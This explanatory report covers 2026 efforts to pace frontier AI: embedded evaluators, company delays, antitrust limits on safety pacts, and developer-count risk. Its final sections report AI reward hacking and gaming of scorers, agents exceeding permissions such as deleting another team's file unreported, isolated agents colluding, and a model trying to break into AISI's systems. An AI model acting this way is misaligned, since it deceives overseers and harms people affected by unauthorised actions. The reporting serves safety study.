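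These terms were better than people had reason to expect. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, out of concern for trade secrets. The companies still have more control over other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

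OpenAI signed its own agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team is working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mostly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish its findings.

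Safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal but not the information itself. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

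Both arrangements check whether a company's safeguards work. A pacing agreement would need someone to tell Anthropic whether OpenAI is slowing down, and vice versa, and neither arrangement is set up to do that. METR now works inside both companies and would be an obvious candidate, but each company would have to let it report on unreleased models in a way that reassured the other without revealing how the models work.

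### Delays and waiting periods

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced the clearest limit on pace that any company had set itself. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He still thought a complete pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

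Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half the best open-weight model's 93-day lag behind closed models in early December. But he acknowledged, in a note described by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

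Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original and new dates, and alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. There is some indirect support for the delay, because Anthropic had told investors in its October 26 stock-market filing that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

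Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety work may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend.

An invented example shows how such a wait would work. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the old model's help and 120 days with the new model's help. The delay is

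wait × (1 − 120/180)

because researchers still make progress with the old model while they wait. A 14-day wait delays the next model by about 5 days and a 90-day wait by 30. If the new model were so capable that it could cut the job to 30 days, a 90-day wait would add 75 days, so the next model would take 105 days. Anthropic's 14-day rule would add only about 12. The longer wait would therefore be fairly cheap while AI speeds up research modestly, but would hold back a sudden acceleration. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

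A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which would rise as safeguards improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, beginning with whether people can reliably monitor the model. They wrote that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They gave the competitive disadvantage of that pause as one reason for common standards. They also said they wanted many companies to succeed rather than a single winner, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, so they see no conflict between competition and shared limits.

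OpenAI suggests measuring a model's general ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure would help, because an agreement to stop at a certain level only works if every company measures that level the same way. But OpenAI's published figures use its internal code, which outsiders can't test, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare across laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei leaves those decisions to the law, and wants public agencies or licensed outside organisations to test models and regulators to have the power to block their training or release.

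The year's main steps differ in who took them and whether anyone outside could verify them:

| Step | Taken by | Force | Outside verification | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops pause commitments, February | One company | Voluntary | – | Removes a possible limit |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | More than 1,200 individuals | Request to government | – | None |
| Talks on safety standards, from summer | Three companies | Voluntary | None | None announced |
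| OpenAI pauses training, July and September | One company | Voluntary | None public | Temporary limit |
| White House accord, September | Six companies | Voluntary | Auditors chosen by each company | None, adds checks |
| METR at Anthropic, October | One company | Voluntary | Broad access, few limits on publishing | None, adds checks |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November | One company | Voluntary | Narrower access | None, adds checks |
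| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | One company | Voluntary | None public | Limit |

The companies' joint steps either added checks or produced only talks, while every limit on pace came from one company acting alone. Outsiders could verify these limits less than any of the other measures.

### What the companies released in the meantime

The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November.

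The new models were also unusually capable. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the organisation's general index, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would have taken about four months at the old rate. Judging by public models, AI progress sped up in the two months after the leading developers called for it to slow down.

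Release dates are a delayed measure of pacing, however. Companies had probably begun training most of these models before September, and Anthropic's postponed run would not have produced anything to sell by November anyway. If pacing has had an effect, it should appear as a gap in releases during 2027. Anthropic has also put some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Earlier in the year it held Mythos back from February to June, which Amodei thinks lost it much of a lead of several months. If his account is accurate, these delays set Anthropic back. But the companies could also have held back finished models in the autumn, and they mostly sold them.

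### The number of firms, the scare and the government

There were about as many leading developers in February, when Anthropic gave up its pause commitments, as in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, so the small number can't explain why the companies changed their position. The two reasons Amodei gives, the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration of AI research, are better explanations. The accord's ban on models hacking into systems also followed incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission.

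The small number of firms probably made it easier for them to act once they were worried. Three companies could begin talks without a formal organisation, and Altman could match Amodei's promise on evaluators within a day. The five developers that signed the accord are the five that Epoch AI tracks as the leading American developers, so one meeting was enough to include them all. With twenty developers, some would almost certainly have stayed away, and the others could have used that as a reason to do less.

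The government shaped what they agreed. Meta and SpaceXAI were not in the talks Lehane described, but both signed at the White House. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, and the document he signed contained only checks. His involvement may therefore have brought in more companies but made it harder to include anything about pace. Political pressure continued after the signing. OpenAI presented its November assessors as support for its commitments under the accord in the same week that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit can't have been the main reason for the assessors, since Altman had promised evaluators two months earlier.

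The strongest version of the coordination case also holds that a few developers who all fear the same disaster can agree to slow down. In September, four of the five companies said they wanted to. Under many of the repeated-game conditions, five firms are few enough to sustain such an agreement if they can detect a breach quickly, but the companies never set up a way to do that. OpenAI complained in November that a laboratory that slows down can't tell whether the others are doing the same. Chinese developers were also outside the accord, and Moonshot released its latest open-weight model on November 4. The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that a small field can agree on checks that require little sacrifice, but they offer little evidence that it will agree to forgo progress. Three months is, however, a short time to negotiate such an agreement.

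### Karpf's objection

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to companies setting the pace of AI development at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm.

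Karpf's most specific criticism concerns evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and backs the requirement with large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's own funders pay the evaluators competitive salaries, he doubts that they will be independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

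The terms METR obtained in October address some of this, because an auditor that can publish without the company's approval is harder to silence. They don't cover pay or future employment. Karpf also overstates how far Amodei trusts companies to regulate themselves. The September essay already asked governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere. In November Amodei went further, writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. His proposals were considerably stricter than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which let evaluators certify themselves.

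Other critics think Anthropic's conduct matters more than its proposals. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to advance faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the group's newsletter.

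Anthropic's six-week delay partly answers that charge, and its filing shows that it had decided on the delay before the statement appeared. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, but under present law the company makes that judgement itself, and its critics have no way to check it.

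## When a safety agreement breaks competition law

No two companies agreed to slow down in 2026, perhaps partly because such an agreement might have been illegal. American law generally bans competitors from jointly limiting what they make, and a joint limit on how fast AI improves closely resembles that. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued his company and three others whose leaders had supported the essay.

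### What a safety pact has in common with a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually by raising prices or selling less. The repeated-game condition for keeping a safety agreement applies equally to cartels, so both last longer with few members and good monitoring. The 2023 US merger guidelines list high concentration and easily observed conduct among the signs that firms may collude. People who favour a concentrated industry for safety rely on the same features.

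A slowdown can also be profitable. Suppose three developers together earn $60 billion a year, spend half of it running their models, and each spend another $10 billion a year on a new model. They break even. If they agree to release a new model every two years instead, and customers have no alternative, each developer saves $5 billion a year. Customers pay the same and wait longer for improvements. The contract could be the same whether the developers feared a catastrophe or only wanted to save money.

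Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works better if the companies commit firmly, notify one another, verify compliance and penalise any that leave. But each of those features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### The two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

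Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court does not ask whether it had a good purpose or did any harm. Price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up customers are illegal per se, and agreements to limit output usually are too. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1918, for example, the Supreme Court examined the history, purpose and effects of a Chicago Board of Trade rule that froze grain dealers' bids overnight, and upheld it. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between the two tests to decide whether a pacing agreement is legal.

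The ancillary-restraints doctrine helps courts decide whether to judge a restraint under the rule of reason or treat it as illegal per se. A restraint is ancillary if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary for it. For example, someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business. Courts judge that promise under the rule of reason. If two rival bakers agree to bake less bread and have no joint activity that the agreement supports, the restraint is "naked" and illegal per se.

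Suppose three AI developers build a shared test of whether models can break into computer networks, and promise not to train their models on its questions. The promise limits how each developer can train its models, but the test would be worthless without it, so it is a good candidate for an ancillary restraint. A promise to keep capability gains below a set amount each year is harder to defend this way. The developers could argue that their joint safety research needs the extra time, but they could do that research without slowing down.

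Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress to change the law.

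Felstead thinks a case about AI might turn out differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had no part in any sale. A pause that begins only when a model fails a test is also much narrower than a ban on all competitive bidding. But a company's chief lawyer has to consider the chance of winning and also the years of litigation. A losing company would owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

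The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, damages can be limited to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, and the winning side may recover legal fees. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research results. The Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Developers could therefore rely on it while jointly studying how to control a dangerous model, but not if they agree to keep such models off the market until they have finished.

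### From incident reports to a joint speed limit

The legal risk rises as companies move from exchanging information about dangers to making joint decisions about products.

| Form of coordination | Likely legal risk | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents, flaws and misuse | Low | Revealing release plans or other commercial secrets |
| Joint safety research and common tests | Low to moderate | Shutting out rivals, or revealing what unreleased models can do |
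| Shared conditions for releasing a model | Moderate to high | Deciding together when products may go on sale |
| A joint limit on capability growth | High | Restricting output and innovation directly |

There is a precedent for sharing incident reports. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. An AI developer could similarly tell its rivals how a group of agents escaped from a test environment. Telling them when the repaired model would go on sale would be riskier. Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, according to Felstead, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

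OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models to avoid attracting regulators' attention. Testing unreleased models would do more for safety because developers could fix problems before release, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell. An outside evaluator could avoid much of this problem by testing both companies' models and telling each company only whether the other's models passed.

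Joint safety work can also harm companies outside the group. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an exclusive consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to find and repair flaws in critical digital infrastructure. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the consortium could break antitrust law, and called on regulators to make sure it does not become a front for a cartel. Opening membership on equal terms would reduce that risk, but it would also give more people access to a powerful hacking tool.

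Release conditions are harder to classify. Section 1 doesn't prohibit a developer from deciding by itself to hold back any model that fails a cybersecurity test, because that involves no agreement. But if five developers promise one another to do so, they are jointly deciding when products may reach customers. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability pauses and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the scheme raises little legal concern if each company chooses freely whether to pause, but a great deal if they sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

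A joint limit on capability growth carries the most risk. As Holland & Knight summarises it, Amodei's proposal would let companies limit the computing power they use for training, the way they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. A developer needs all three to make a better product. The firm contrasts a collective promise to slow capability growth with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would be far more likely to accept the second promise, but that promise would not stop a race between developers.

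### The car-makers that agreed not to do better

Competitors can form an illegal cartel without discussing prices. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. For more than five years, the three carmakers had held technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

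The European Union's main rule against cartels, Article 101 of its founding treaty, mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The Commission had never before punished a cartel for that alone, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It allowed some of what the engineers had discussed, such as a common filler neck for the tanks and quality standards for the fluid. The American government had made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the large American car-makers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled that year.

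AI companies could make the same mistake with a safety standard. Suppose three developers, on their own, would wait 7, 21 and 45 days after training a model before using it for further research. A common minimum of 14 days makes the first developer wait longer and doesn't restrict the other two, so the average wait rises from about 24 days to 27. If they instead agree that everyone will wait exactly 14 days, the average falls to 14, because the two more careful developers have agreed to shorten their waits. The second agreement resembles the car-makers'. To avoid this, a written standard should state that any member may exceed it.

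A limit on AI capability is meant to make the product safer, whereas the car-makers' agreement left the air dirtier. But the limit restricts technical development even more plainly. European law allows some restrictive agreements that bring wider benefits, if the restrictions are indispensable, consumers get a fair share of the benefits and substantial competition remains. The last condition is hard for an agreement on the pace of development to meet, because such an agreement works best when every frontier developer joins. Developers with European customers would also have to satisfy the European Commission, whatever the American government promised them.

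### The September lawsuit

On September 18, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They filed the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

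Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as an offer and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite the July petition in which AI employees acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

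The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway, citing their discussion of a waiver. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need one. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later his policy chief confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for weeks. If courts accept the plaintiffs' argument, other companies may be more reluctant to ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

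The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their objection closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

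The companies have a good argument that they made no agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals isn't enough. The September statements set no limit, starting date or penalty. The talks that OpenAI confirmed seemed to concern safety standards, and the companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn.

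But an agreement can be illegal even if it is unsigned and public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each received the same proposal, knew the others had received it, and went along with it. The FTC has also objected to one-sided public offers. In 2006 it settled charges that Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, had used a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war.

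Since the suit began, Anthropic has announced that it delayed training its next model, and OpenAI has disclosed that it paused some training in September. The plaintiffs could argue that the companies were carrying out the agreement, while the companies could argue that they were acting separately and for their own reasons. The plaintiffs say that acting separately is lawful.

Subscribers would also have to show a loss, which is difficult when the alleged harm is being denied a better model that does not yet exist. But the damages could be large. If, for example, 20 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes six months of service worth 5 percent less to them, each loses $6. Together they lose $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

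### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Altman thinks OpenAI could start without one. These positions are compatible if they had different things in mind, since exchanging test methods probably needs no special permission and limiting the pace of development might. But AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

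Even a waiver for a joint slowdown would give the companies only limited protection. Federal agencies can promise not to prosecute, but they can't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. Only Congress can exempt the companies from federal antitrust law. The waiver Amodei requested would not have prevented the September lawsuit, although a judge might have given the agencies' opinion some weight.

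Current and former officials were mostly unsympathetic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compared the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption to "moat-digging", Mondaq reports. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law doesn't forbid genuine collaboration on safety. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an exemption, according to Huamani.

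David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman in a post to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like. They would also gain from being careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose a developer to huge claims for damages.

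Sacks is right that either company may legally slow down alone. But he also says the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two of them to "agree not to build it", which is risky advice because section 1 may prohibit that kind of agreement. He also overlooks that either company could lose its lead by slowing down alone.

Smaller developers feared that a slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). He expected that whoever had the best model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the same objection to any blanket slowdown that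 companies arrange in private. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leading company or shut down.

Their objection applies best to a freeze that covers everyone, because Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind until the freeze ended. If only the leaders slowed down, to half their earlier speed, the institute would catch up in a year. Amodei prefers limits like this, which apply only to the most capable models. Subscribers could still complain about slower improvement, so even a pact that was fair to smaller rivals might be illegal.

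Felstead rejects a general exemption for AI companies but wants clearer protection for safety work. He proposes that Congress amend the cooperative research law to allow temporary limits on output, subject to review, when a specific danger has appeared. Congress could also exempt sharing information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. Without Congress, the agencies could publish new guidance, or companies could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department gives its view of a plan before the companies carry it out.

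The agencies were already replacing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. They were still working on the new guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for partners with no more than 20 percent of a market between them. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been far outside it, since together they take more than half of generative AI revenue. The zone also excluded agreements that are illegal per se. New guidance would have to address safety agreements directly to be of much use to the leading developers.

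In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose instead to give the companies' safety talks a proper structure until Washington provides real leadership. Officials supervising these talks could end a discussion that drifted from hacking incidents to release dates, but their presence would not make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. For the same reason, President Trump's signature on the White House accord would not protect companies that used its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace.

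On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust specialists discuss whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred ordinary regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives to protect the public. Another noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. A third doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case, and preferred guidance to a new law because the agencies can correct guidance more easily. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without defined limits would gradually weaken competition.

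### What companies can probably do already

Developers seem free to share technical reports of incidents, attacks and defences, as long as they leave out prices, customers and product plans. They can probably also do joint safety research and develop common tests, if outsiders can use the results on fair terms. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with concerns.

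Each company can also admit evaluators, set its own waiting period or delay a model, as Anthropic did, if it decides independently. Announcing such a step is legally safer than offering to take it if a rival does the same. Acting independently suits precautions a company would take anyway, but it gives no assurance that rivals will also slow down, and a costly slowdown is worthwhile only with that assurance.

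Shared release conditions are the best candidate for a business review, in which the Justice Department can say in advance whether it would object to an agreement. In a modest agreement, every developer might commit to fixing a specified flaw before release and having an independent evaluator confirm the repair. The agreement could expire after a few months. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but the companies would have a clear record of what they had agreed to and why.

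Companies probably can't agree on a general limit to capability growth without a change in the law. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A law would also bind every developer, whether there were five or twenty, without needing their agreement. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory waiting period takes this approach. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but President Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto a bill.

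## Whether more developers make catastrophe more likely

A law that bound every developer would make the number of developers less important. Without one, a larger field could be more dangerous even if developers weren't racing each other, because some harms require only one developer to fail. The damage from an outage depends on how many people were using the model. But if someone uses a model to make a contagious virus, it hardly matters whether the model's developer had 40 percent of the market or 1 percent. The same is true of AI agents that escape and copy themselves across the internet.

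### The chance of at least one failure

Let q be the chance that a developer causes such a catastrophe in a given year. The developer avoids one with probability 1 − q. If the risks are independent, all n developers avoid one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody knows what q is. With an invented value of 2 percent, the formula gives:

| Developers | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
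|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |

In any one year, twenty developers are between five and six times as likely as three to cause a catastrophe, but even three have almost an even chance of causing one within a decade. Making each developer safer can lower the risk more than reducing their number. If q, each developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, were 0.2 percent, twenty developers would have a 3.9 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, which is lower than the chance for three developers when q is 2 percent.

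### How the result changes with the assumptions

Some developers are more dangerous than others. Three careful developers, each with a q of 0.5 percent, have a combined risk of 1.5 percent a year. Adding seventeen more like them raises the risk to 9.5 percent, but adding just one careless developer with a q of 10 percent to the original three raises it to 11.3 percent.

The developers also share some of their risk because they use similar methods. Suppose half of each developer's 2 percent comes from a flaw in a common training technique that would affect every developer at once. The yearly risk is then 3.9 percent with three developers and 19 percent with twenty. If the whole 2 percent came from that flaw, the risk would be 2 percent however many developers there were. Each extra developer therefore adds less risk when failures are correlated, although correlation also makes a backup supplier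 less useful during an outage.

The size of a developer may change q as well. If twenty companies divided up the dangerous work that three had been doing, each would have a q of about 0.3 percent, and the total yearly risk would stay just below 6 percent. But newcomers usually add work of their own, and a small company can afford fewer security staff. In race models, more rivals also make each developer less careful. If q rose to 3 percent as the field grew to twenty, the yearly risk would be 46 percent. A developer far behind the frontier adds very little risk, though, if available models can already do everything its model can.

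Finally, a failure becomes a catastrophe only if nobody stops it, and more developers may mean better defences. For twenty developers to be as safe as three, those defences would have to stop about 85 percent of the failures that would otherwise be catastrophic. That might be possible in software, where one patch can protect everyone who installs it, but it is much harder to imagine for a new disease.

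### Large differences in how often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in early December 2026, gives some idea of how much models differ. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the scoring program or doing something it has no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

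Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
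| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Nobody has shown that q is proportional to the cheating rate, but if it were, one developer at Grok's rate would add about as much risk as 64 at Astra's. Small differences in the table mean little because the margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Google has models near both ends, so developers can't be sorted neatly into safe and unsafe ones. How careful a company is with one model is a poor guide to how careful it is with another, and a single developer can add risk by releasing a cheap, less carefully trained model.

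Developers can influence these rates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability and found that every model attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concludes that training methods have a large influence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and linked reinforcement learning to more cheating in comparisons of closely related models.

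### Why cheating is only a proxy for danger

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best reason to take these tests seriously. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. The break-in is also a reason not to rely on the ranking, because OpenAI was responsible for it and ranked first five months later, in December.

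A cheating rate depends heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. Cheating doesn't have to involve bad intentions. AISI found that models often described a forbidden action as permitted, and some may really have misunderstood the rules. Misunderstanding can still be dangerous. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

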